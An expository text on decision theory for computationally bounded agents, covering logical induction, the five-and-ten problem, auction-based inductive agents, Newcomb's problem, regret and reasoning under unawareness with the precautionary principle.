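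Oesterheld and colleagues describe two decisions that the standard theory cannot handle for this reason. In the first, one option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Expected utility theory recommends calculating the digit and taking the bet if it is 1, but no computer is likely to manage that. Most people would take the 0.6, because a digit that nobody can predict seems worth about 0.5. This reasoning does not apply to a logically omniscient agent, which would know the digit. Savage had already used remote digits of π to illustrate the difficulty in 1967.

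The second decision is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the agent chooses between a safe option that always pays 1/2 and a risky option whose payment depends on what the agent's own program does when it faces this same choice.

| The agent's program takes | Safe option pays | Risky option pays |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 |
| Risky | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, does not choose at random and always takes the better option. It knows its own program, so it knows what it will choose. If it will take the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it should take the risky one. If it will take the risky option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the safe one. Either way it would have to do the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist. The offer is artificial, but in any game between players who try to predict each other,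 the value of an option can also depend on whether the player is expected to choose it.

One response is to have the designer solve the problem instead of the agent. Stuart Russell and colleagues call a program boundedly optimal if it performs best of all the programs a given machine could run. Such programs are generally hard to find, though, and the designer may run into the same paradoxes. Oesterheld and colleagues have a more modest aim. Their theory requires only that an agent facing an endless series of decisions learns to make them well in the long run. It does not try to specify the best use of ten hours of computing time, or the right odds on an unproved conjecture.

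### Logical induction

The theory of bounded inductive rationality builds on Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They imagine a market where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the probability assigned to the statement. A separate process slowly publishes proofs, and the method aims to find good prices long before the proofs appear.

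The prices are good if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders every day, and it is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the number of days. It exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share every day. Once the proof appears, each new share brings a profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

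A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose someone can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one. A trader that buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program, called a logical inductor, can calculate prices that no efficient trader can exploit. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this large trader would not trade.

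This solves the problem of the remote digits of π. Suppose the market keeps pricing the claim that a remote decimal digit is a 7 at 8 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s and nobody can predict which, a trader that buys every such share will gain an average of 2 cents per share. The price has to approach 10 cents to prevent this.

Self-reference causes no contradiction either. A sentence that states that its own price is below 50 cents is true at 49 cents and false at 51. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so there is always a price between buying and selling at which the trader does neither.

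A logical inductor is a theoretical model that is far too slow for practical use. Nobody can calculate in advance how long it will take to reach good prices.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent that maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities can fail even in a trivial decision. The agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It picks the act with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking that act.

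Suppose, with invented figures, that the market gives "the agent takes $10" a probability of 0.001, made up of 0.0001 for "the agent takes $10 and receives $10" and 0.0009 for taking $10 and receiving nothing. The expected utility of taking $10 is then 10 · 0.0001/0.001, or $1. The market correctly values taking $5 at $5, so the agent takes $5. Both sentences about taking $10 are false, which is consistent with their low prices. The ratio between those prices is badly wrong, but no result ever corrects it.

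A single trader with most of the market's wealth can keep these prices in place. It bets that the agent will receive nothing if it takes $10. The bet is void because the agent takes $5, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues had already noted that they could not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. "The agent takes $10" can be such a statement when the agent runs a fixed program.

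In the comments on Garrabrant's post, one reader suggests making the traders start each decision with a reasonable probability for every act. The reply is that this would not help, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes $10. Another commenter points out that the agent could prove that taking $10 yields $10, so a market that accounts for such proofs would solve this example. The problem is harder when the agent cannot prove what its acts would bring and has to learn from experience.

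A more direct remedy is to make the agent try each act at random with a small probability. It then takes $10 nearly all the time, but occasional random acts could be disastrous for an agent that makes many important decisions. Because nobody can predict random acts, they may also have different results from deliberate ones.

For example, suppose the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it will take $5. If it takes $5 in 99 rounds out of 100, the bonus is $99 whichever act it takes, because the market cannot predict the random exceptions. The agent receives $104 when it takes $5 and $109 when it takes $10, so it learns to take $10. The market's probability that it will take $5 then falls to about 1%, and the agent ends up with about $11 a round. Similarly, an agent that explores at random will learn to defect against an opponent that tries to imitate it,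 because the opponent cannot predict the random defections and so does not punish them.

Garrabrant's second obstacle involves a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit, while the predictor considers both values equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects the agent to take $5 whenever the bit is 0.

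| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if the bit is 0 and $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent will nevertheless learn to take $10 every time. When the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so taking $5 would only cost it money. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. Garrabrant compares the problem to poker, where players benefit from acting the same way whatever cards they hold.

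Updateless decision theory solves such problems by choosing a whole policy using the probabilities the agent held before it learned the bit. This is difficult to combine with logical induction because a logical inductor has no fixed prior for the agent to return to. Before learning the bit, the agent would also want to change its own program, if it could, to commit itself to the second policy.

A post from September 2026 in LessWrong's *embedded agency* collection interprets the first obstacle differently. The order in which a logical inductor considers its traders affects which of them have the most influence, and the post treats this order as a built-in preference. On this reading, an agent that keeps taking $5 strongly prefers taking $5, and a utility function that ranks $10 higher does not describe it. Someone who wants different behaviour should change the order of the traders.

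This interpretation works if preferences only summarise what an agent does. But the agent's program compares expected amounts of money and picks the larger. The agent takes $5 because it has a false belief about the alternative, so calling the result a preference hides the error from anyone who built the agent to earn money. The practical advice also has a weakness, since the designer would need to know in advance which traders will be misleading.

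### Recommendations and promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the five-and-ten problem with a theory that doesn't use the rewards of options the agent didn't choose. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and estimates the reward for its choice, then receives the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1.

The agent learns from a list of hypotheses. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The list might contain every program that runs within some time limit, or every neural network of a certain size. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements.

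**No overestimation** requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average. If L is the sum of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds, then L/T must have a limit of zero or less, or at least never stay above zero by any fixed amount.

**Coverage** depends on how often a hypothesis outpromises the agent, meaning that its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens only finitely often, coverage requires no tests. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total of (reward − promise) over these tests, and it must fall without limit across the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

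Neither requirement achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 has nothing to test, because no hypothesis can promise more. Together, the requirements force the agent to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose promised rewards materialize, and then to earn what it has estimated.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a bet on a new, more remote binary digit of π and a certain payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises x. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimate is at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its record gains 0.01 per test on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually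 be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for every promise below 1/2. The agent must therefore earn, on average, the larger of 1/2 and x. It can do this only by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking the payment when x is above 1/2, apart from a vanishing share of rounds.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 per round in the long run. Because it receives nothing whenever it takes the risky option, it learns to take the safe one almost always. This avoids the contradiction because the agent never has to estimate the value of the option it declines.

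Oesterheld and colleagues show why the agent needs the promises and cannot just follow the hypotheses that have earned the most when tested. Suppose the agent chooses a number and receives it as its reward. In poor rounds it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and in rich rounds 0.6 or 0.9.

| Method | Reward in poor rounds | Reward in rich rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest number | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Take the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest if there is none | 0.4 | 0.6 |

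If the agent tests the first method only in poor rounds and the second only in rich rounds, their averages will be 0.4 and 0.6, and it will choose the worse method. Promises correct for the difference between rounds because the first method can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and its results will match that promise whenever the agent tests it. Testing at random would also remove the bias, as in a randomised medical trial, but it requires a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict.

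### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account, and the agent runs an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent earned.
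4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, so that even a hypothesis with a terrible record eventually gets another chance. But the average amount handed out per round must shrink to zero.

The five-and-ten problem shows how the auction works. Let $5 be a reward of 0.5 and $10 a reward of 1. There are three hypotheses:

- Modest: take $5 and expect 0.5.
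- Boastful: take $5 and expect 0.9.
- Accurate: take $10 and expect 1.

In this invented example they start with 0.50, 0.90 and 0.30, and each receives an allowance of 0.12/n after round n.

| Round | Modest bid | Boastful bid | Accurate bid | Act | Reward | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | $5 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 | $5 | 0.5 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 | $5 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
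| 4 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | $5 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | $10 | 1 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | $10 | 1 | 0 |

The hypothesis that overpromises wins four times and loses money each time, while the accurate hypothesis saves its allowances until it can outbid the others. After its first win, the accurate hypothesis has enough money to bid the full reward it promises, and the agent takes $10 from then on.

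A hypothesis here can only recommend an act of its own, and if it wins, the agent takes that act and learns the result. It cannot bet that an act recommended by another hypothesis would turn out badly, so the misleading trader in the five-and-ten problem has no counterpart.

The agent never stops testing hypotheses, but tests of bad ones become rare. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 must bid more than 0.5 to beat the safe option, and it gets nothing back. If its allowance is 1/n in round n, its allowances will total about 14.4 after a million rounds, enough for at most 28 tests.

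### What the theory guarantees

By the first theorem, this construction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, provided they all run within the same time limit. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than that limit. It can begin with a few hypotheses and add others arbitrarily slowly.

To prove that the agent doesn't overestimate, Oesterheld and colleagues add up the hypotheses' accounts. No hypothesis with money can bid more than it has, so no account in use falls below zero. Anything the winners pay beyond what the agent earns must therefore come from the allowances, whose average per round tends to zero.

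The proof of coverage also relies on the accounts. A hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate but does not win must have too little money to bid its full promise. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis has lost an unlimited total of allowances, and it can lose money only in tests where the reward was less than its bid.

A second theorem shows that the extra computing time is unavoidable. Suppose the agent could run within the same limit as its hypotheses. One of them could then calculate what the agent will do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. As long as infinitely many rounds have both another option and an estimate below 1, this hypothesis would keep outpromising the agent, but the agent would never test it. The proof resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, but the consequence is milder because the agent only needs to be somewhat more powerful than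 the hypotheses it considers.

The third theorem is that if the agent can efficiently identify, in every round, an option that pays at least some known amount, its average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount. This hypothesis can never fail a test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. So nobody can keep taking money from the agent forever if it can always walk away.

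A fourth theorem extends this to payoffs that only look random. Suppose an option's payoffs have a known average, and no rule that the agent has time to compute can pick out rounds in which the average is different. The agent will then earn at least that average in the long run. The agent's own choice of test rounds is one of the rules that cannot pick out such rounds, so a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the average gains a little per test, and the agent has to accept its promises. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for truly random lotteries, and an agent that chooses only among lotteries with efficiently computable means learns through testing to maximise expected utility, which Savage assumed in his axioms.

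### Cooperation between inductive agents

The fifth theorem concerns two such agents that play the same game every round, each caring only about its current reward. It states that any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can secure alone is possible, at least approximately. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure at least 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Two agents could therefore cooperate almost all the time, even though a lone defector gets 3.

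The proof constructs a pair of agents. Suppose both cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds and always estimate their payoff at 1.9, slightly less than they earn on average. In the remaining rounds, one tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.9, while the other chooses whatever act is worst for the tester. The hypothesis "defect and expect 3" then earns only 1 in each test. Its record keeps falling, so the tester is entitled to reject it.

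Oesterheld and colleagues find this result compelling because players who use fictitious play or minimise regret always end up defecting. Cooperation in repeated games is usually explained by players' fear of later retaliation, but these agents ignore later rounds.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Other pairs of agents could meet the same two requirements and defect almost all the time. The cooperative pair also depends on the partner defecting exactly when the agent tests defection, whereas defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 3. A critic could fairly call this biased testing, the problem that promises were supposed to solve. Promises prevent the agent from underrating a hypothesis that always delivers the reward it promises, but not one whose success depends on when the agent tests it.

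### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected beforehand that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that such a predictor is possible in principle, because brains obey the laws of physics and a large enough computer could simulate a brain.

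Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the agent's choice cannot change what is already inside them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box contains a million. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Taking both still yields a thousand more than taking one, so causal decision theory again recommends taking both.

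Boundedly rational inductive agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Dividing the payments by $1,001,000 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The following table is for a predictor that is always right.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Reward when tested | Change in record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Take both and expect both prizes | 1 | 0.001 | −0.999 |
| Take both and expect only $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

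The first hypothesis always predicts its reward accurately, so the agent's estimate must rise to 0.999, and the agent can get that much only by taking one box. The second hypothesis fails every test. The third is accurate, but the reward it predicts is too small to affect the agent's choice.

The agent reaches the evidential answer just by observing what it receives, without calculating how probable the million is given each choice. Oesterheld and colleagues note that decision theorists have not produced a formal account of how to assign those probabilities. This works only if the predictor also foresees the agent's tests. If it predicted one box even when the agent was about to test the second hypothesis, the test would yield both prizes and the hypothesis would gain support. The random exploration in the previous example failed for the same reason. An auction that uses no random numbers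 avoids this problem if the predictor can run the agent's program.

This result will not persuade a defender of causal decision theory. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes, everyone agrees that a person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should, if they can, commit beforehand to taking one box, so that their future self carries out the plan automatically. The dispute is about what someone should choose when they have made no commitment and the boxes' contents are already fixed. A theory of what an agent learns over many rounds shows that one-boxers become richer, which both sides accept, but it does not settle that single choice.

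### Slow learning and short horizons

These guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent may bet badly on the digits of π for any finite number of rounds and still meet both requirements. The auction can also be slow. Oesterheld and colleagues give 1/(n · i²) as a possible allowance for hypothesis i in round n. Suppose all accounts start at zero, the first hypothesis recommends taking $5 and promises 0.5, and the tenth recommends taking $10 and promises 1. If no other hypothesis interferes, it will take about 3 · 10^21 rounds before the tenth has enough in its account to bid more than 0.5.

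Replacing n with √n makes the allowances larger, so the tenth hypothesis needs only about 660 rounds, but bad hypotheses then also receive more money to waste on tests. The order of the list still matters. If "take $10" came second instead of tenth, it would need only four rounds even with the original allowance. The order therefore acts much like a prior, as it does for the traders in logical induction.

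Another limitation is that the agent is myopic: it tries to maximize its reward in the present round, regardless of what happens afterwards. Suppose one lever pays 0.9 every round, while another pays 1 once and leaves the agent with nothing forever after. The hypothesis "pull the second lever and expect 1" promises more than the 0.9 the agent earns from the first. If the agent never pulled the second lever, it would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without testing it, which violates coverage. The theory therefore requires the agent to pull the second lever eventually, and so to earn nothing from then on.

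AIXI could avoid this trap if its prior gave enough weight to the danger, because it plans ahead. A boundedly rational inductive agent cannot use a warning about later rounds, because a hypothesis's record counts only immediate rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different auction, which accepts bids on combinations of decisions, might let the agent plan across rounds. They do not develop the idea, and long-term planning remains an open problem.

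### Regret as a rival standard

Oesterheld and colleagues also reject low regret as a requirement of rationality. The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows part of the difficulty. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 0.5 per round, but the risky option would have paid 1 in every round, so its regret is 0.5 per round. An agent that alternates between the options earns only 0.25 per round. With the payoffs it faced, always taking either option would have averaged 0.5, so its regret is only 0.25. No deterministic agent can guarantee lower regret, yet the alternating agent earns half as much as the agent that always takes the safe option.

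Unpredictable random choices would remove this difficulty, but Oesterheld and colleagues use a variant of Newcomb's problem to argue that minimizing regret is still the wrong goal. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the first of two acts. The first act gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more.

| Probability of the first act | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
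| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Regret equals p²/4, so the agent minimises it by never choosing the first act, but this policy earns the lowest possible reward. The second act always looks slightly better than the first, but both acts become less valuable as the agent becomes more likely to choose the second. If the second act instead paid the same as the first, every policy would have zero regret, although always choosing the first act would earn three times as much as never choosing it.

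These examples are convincing, but they all depend on an environment that responds to the agent's choice or to its probability of choosing an act. In other environments, regret has several advantages. One is that it has a definite bound for a finite number of rounds, while the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues has no comparable bound on how soon its agent will do well.

Regret minimization also makes better use of evidence when the agent can see what other acts would have earned. For the commuter with two navigation apps, exponential weights updates both apps' scores every day, while the auction updates an app's record only on days when the commuter follows it.

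A method may give good advice without being able to predict how much that advice will earn. Suppose an investment adviser usually picks the best fund, but the whole market rises and falls unpredictably. Promising too high a return will damage the adviser's record, and promising too low a return will lose auctions to less useful advisers. A regret minimiser does not need promises, because it compares what the advisers would have earned over the same period.

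Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice. To predict such an agent's choice, an opponent would need its program, the exact state of its machine and any random input from its sensors. But they object that a general theory of rational choice should not depend on this ability. That is a weak reason for a designer to give up a numerical bound if the agent has a reliable source of random numbers and its choices do not affect later rounds.

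## Reasoning from past surprises to possibilities not yet thought of

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can begin with a few hypotheses and add others later, but its designer chooses in advance the program that generates them. In many real decisions, nobody has thought of some possibility that matters. This is called unawareness, and it differs from thinking a possibility improbable because nobody has assigned the possibility a probability that new evidence could raise.

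Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, a cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep paying people to uproot it by hand. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, not whether it might eat native plants instead. If she thinks of this later, her table of acts and states will need a new column, which conditioning cannot add because it can only remove columns. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin examine whether someone in her position can have good reason to think that a column is missing, and how she should then choose.

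### The full game and the perceived game

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) describe a decision as a game, a tree of moves by the players and by nature, which stands for chance. The full game contains every sequence of moves that could occur. At each point, the player to move perceives a restricted game that leaves out some of these sequences. The remaining chance moves keep their relative probabilities. For example, if nature's three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a player who overlooks the last assigns the other two probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

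As the game goes on, players can become aware of more sequences, and they never forget one they have considered. Grant and Quiggin admit that the assumption of perfect memory is unrealistic, since people with limited powers of reasoning presumably forget things too.

In this model, an agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every sequence the agent perceives and has not ruled out. The belief can still be false, because the agent may have overlooked the actual sequence. Grant and Quiggin prove that an agent can never believe it is unaware of anything. It can describe only the moves in its perceived game, and it is aware of every statement it can make about them. So "There is something I am unaware of" is false in every sequence it considers.

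This result depends on how the model represents unawareness. In a different model by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which separates explicit from implicit knowledge, an agent can know that it is unaware of something.

### Support from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin think a sensible agent can still reach this conclusion by induction. They define a statement as having support by historical induction if the agent believes it was true at some point in the past and does not believe it was ever false.

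Suppose the conservationist once released a beetle that unexpectedly became a pest. She now knows that she was unaware of something before the release. She has never found that her view of a decision was complete. Induction therefore supports the claim that she is overlooking something now. Grant and Quiggin compare this to the argument in the philosophy of science that present theories are probably flawed because many successful past theories turned out to be false.

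The definition sets a low standard, since a single surprise is enough, however many decisions went as expected. An agent can easily discover an oversight but can hardly ever establish that there was none. Read strictly, the definition also fails after a period without discoveries. An agent in this model always believes that its current view is complete, so it should believe that its view was complete during that period too. Grant and Quiggin mention such periods in their informal account, but their proof does not cover them.

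Other people's oversights provide a second kind of support. Grant and Quiggin adapt an example by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, in which a buyer can offer to purchase a firm from its owner. To use invented figures, suppose the firm is worth 100 apart from two possibilities, an even chance of a business opportunity that would add 40 and an even chance of a lawsuit that would cost 40. The buyer has not thought of the lawsuit and values the firm at 120, while the owner has not thought of the opportunity and values it at 80. Both are glad to trade at 100, although that is the firm's average value and the trade creates no value.

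Each party can see that the other is overlooking something, so by symmetry each has reason to suspect that it is overlooking something the other knows. A rule against trading in such cases seems sensible, but it does not have to exclude all trade. If each party can see how both would gain, Grant and Quiggin find no general reason to expect the gain to disappear once everything is known.

### When an agent can trust its own view

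An agent that suspected an oversight in every decision could never act. Grant and Quiggin therefore also use induction to support confidence. An agent that has always noticed the relevant possibilities at least three moves ahead may trust its analysis when at most three moves remain. More generally, their "Small World Principle" lets the agent assume it is aware of everything relevant if the rest of the game is simple enough. Savage had no criteria for choosing a small world and relied on experience. Grant and Quiggin use this principle to try to describe how experience could guide the choice.

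However, the agent can measure only the complexity of the game it perceives, and the more it overlooks, the simpler the game looks. The conservationist's table has just two states, so her decision might pass the test because the table omits so much. A suitable threshold would have to come from earlier decisions that looked equally simple and turned out well.

### Ruling out acts before maximising

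The agent can use these judgments to choose in two steps. The agent first applies a heuristic to rule out certain acts, such as those whose results may depend on unforeseen possibilities, and then picks the remaining act with the highest expected utility.

A heuristic can never help by the agent's own calculations, because it only removes options, but its value depends on the full game. Grant and Quiggin adapt a term from the psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer and call a heuristic "ecologically rational" if its expected utility in the full game is at least as high as that of plain maximisation. The agent cannot calculate that expected utility, but might adopt the heuristic on the advice of someone better informed or because it has worked well in similar cases.

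### An environmental decision

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, apply this approach to the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy. A 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin issued a well-known version, which calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. This version also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

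In their example, a decision-maker can approve a project, reject it, or first pay for a study that would reveal any serious hazard. The following invented figures apply the example to the moth:

- Clearing the cactus is worth 10, and leaving things as they are is worth 0.
- The only harm the conservationist has considered is damage to ornamental cactuses, which would cost 4 and has a probability of 1/2.
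- Unknown to her, there is a 0.2 chance that the moth can live on native plants. In that case, there is no harm to ornamental cactuses but an even chance of damage costing 100.
- A study costs 1 and shows whether the moth can live on native plants.

| Strategy | Expected utility in the perceived game | Expected utility in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth without a study | 8 | −1.6 |
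| Do a study, then release unless it reveals a new hazard | 7 | 5.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The conservationist expects a payoff of 10 − 0.5 · 4 = 8 from releasing the moth without a study. The true expected payoff is 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · (10 − 50) = −1.6. A plain maximiser releases the moth at once, because no study result in the perceived game would change the decision.

Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the precautionary principle applies when the agent has a secure option, one whose results do not depend on anything unforeseen. It then excludes every strategy open to unfavourable surprises, that is, every strategy for which past experience supports the claim that unforeseen events could make it worse than the secure option. The conservationist therefore does nothing, because the principle excludes even the study, which might reveal a hazard and leave her with a payoff 1 lower than if she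 had done nothing.

Because this seems too cautious, Grant and Quiggin also propose a modified form that allows a risky strategy if the agent can add a fallback. The agent's expected gain if there is no surprise must exceed its greatest possible loss if there is one. Doing the study first meets this condition, because the expected gain is 7 and the greatest loss is 1.

The strong form does better than plain maximisation only if plain maximisation would do worse than the secure option in the full game. In the example, this happens only if the unforeseen damage is above 84. If it were 60, releasing the moth without a study would be worth 2.4 on average, and doing nothing would be a mistake. Doing the study first is better than releasing the moth at once if the damage is above 30.

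Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not, provided that plain maximisation would lose and a fallback exists. In the example, the modified form does better even if the probability of a surprise is as high as 7/8.

The conservationist can't check most of these conditions, because they depend on damage she hasn't thought of. Grant and Quiggin concede that inductive support doesn't give her a probability. She can still reasonably assume that a surprise is less likely than not, since an agent that is usually surprised understands the problem very poorly. The case for a cheap study is therefore much stronger than the case for doing nothing.

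### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. It forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each creates some risk. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long tests of new drugs protect some patients from side effects but delay useful treatment for others. Strict limits on arsenic may make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

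Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle applies only where there is a secure option, so its strong form always leaves the agent something to do. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it means that the principle does not cover many of Sunstein's cases, since neither coal nor nuclear power is secure. Sunstein's examples also mostly involve risks that people already know about, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can include. Grant and Quiggin designed their heuristic for the risks that such a comparison leaves out.

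Their strongest argument for the principle concerns incentives. Suppose a company would receive the benefit of 10 from releasing the moth and pay for any study, while the public would bear the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the company has no reason to do a study, which costs 1 and could only turn approval into rejection. If the regulator rejects every project that comes without a study, the company gains 9 when a study finds no new hazard and loses 1 when it does. At the probabilities in the example, its expected gain is 7, so it does the study. The argument requires only that the regulator can learn something useful by insisting on a study, so it applies even if the status quo isn't perfectly safe.

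### Surprises from doing nothing

The assumption that the status quo is secure can be wrong, like any other belief about the future. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Coal was then the most common source of energy in Europe, and some people thought importing it was a reasonable alternative. Coal was the familiar option, but it had a harmful effect on the climate that the country's decision-makers did not consider.

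Suppose that if the conservationist does nothing, there is a 0.1 chance that the cactus will cause unforeseen damage of 30. Doing nothing is then worth −3, less than the −1.6 from releasing the moth without a study. The example is based on a real decision that Australia faced in the 1920s. The moth eradicated the cactus, although some other species that Australia introduced to control pests did much less good. An official who followed the strong form and regarded the status quo as secure would have left the cactus to spread.

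If the official instead recognised that inaction could also bring surprises, no option would be secure and the principle would not apply. The official would then return to plain maximisation, using a model that experience suggests is incomplete. The official could compare how often each kind of option has led to bad surprises, but this requires frequencies, which Grant and Quiggin's definition of inductive support does not use.

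### Good surprises

Some surprises are welcome, and much of the purpose of research is to find them. Grant and Quiggin consider a funder choosing between a development project, whose results are predictable, and several research projects. Every research project is worse than the development project when judged only by what the funder can foresee. Grant and Quiggin propose that the funder set a research budget and choose the most promising research project, as long as its foreseeable shortfall relative to the development project is within that budget.

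They give two conditions for this heuristic to do better than plain maximisation. The unforeseen benefits of the research projects must be larger than the budget on average and positively correlated with the projects' foreseeable value. Suppose the budget is 3 and the value of the development project is set at zero.

| Research project | Foreseeable value | Unforeseen benefit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
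| First | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | −7 | 1 | −6 |

The funder chooses the first project and gains 4. But the two conditions are not quite enough. If the unforeseen benefits were 1, 9 and 0, their average would still exceed 3 and the correlation would still be positive, but the first project would be worth −1.

The agent therefore needs to know whether surprises in a given field tend to be good or bad. Past experience may show this clearly for basic research or for the release of foreign species. But an optimist can compare a new technology to electricity and a pessimist can compare it to asbestos, so the agent again has to choose a similarity function.

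### Probabilities after a discovery

Once an agent has discovered a new possibility, it must fit that possibility in with its other beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. They treat each assignment of consequences to acts as a state, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five new states, for a total of nine, while discovering a third act splits each of the four old states in two, for a total of eight.

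An agent can also discover that an act may lead to a consequence it had thought impossible. In Karni and Vierø's example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not realise that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls spread yellow fever.

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk or the agent's choices between acts that differ only in the old states. From this they prove that the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same. If a discovery splits an old state, the ratios use the total probability of its parts. Suppose the conservationist gives a probability of 0.6 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.4 to it starving. If she then thinks of the native plants and gives that possibility a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at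 3 to 2.

The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory does not determine the prior either. The comparison is fair, but the best choice can depend on the number the rule leaves open. In the environmental example, that number is π, the probability of the new hazard. Releasing the moth without a study is worth 8 − 48π, and doing the study first is worth 7 − 8π. Once the conservationist has thought of the hazard, she should release the moth at once if π is below 1/40, do the study if π is between 1/40 and 7/8, and do nothing if it is higher.

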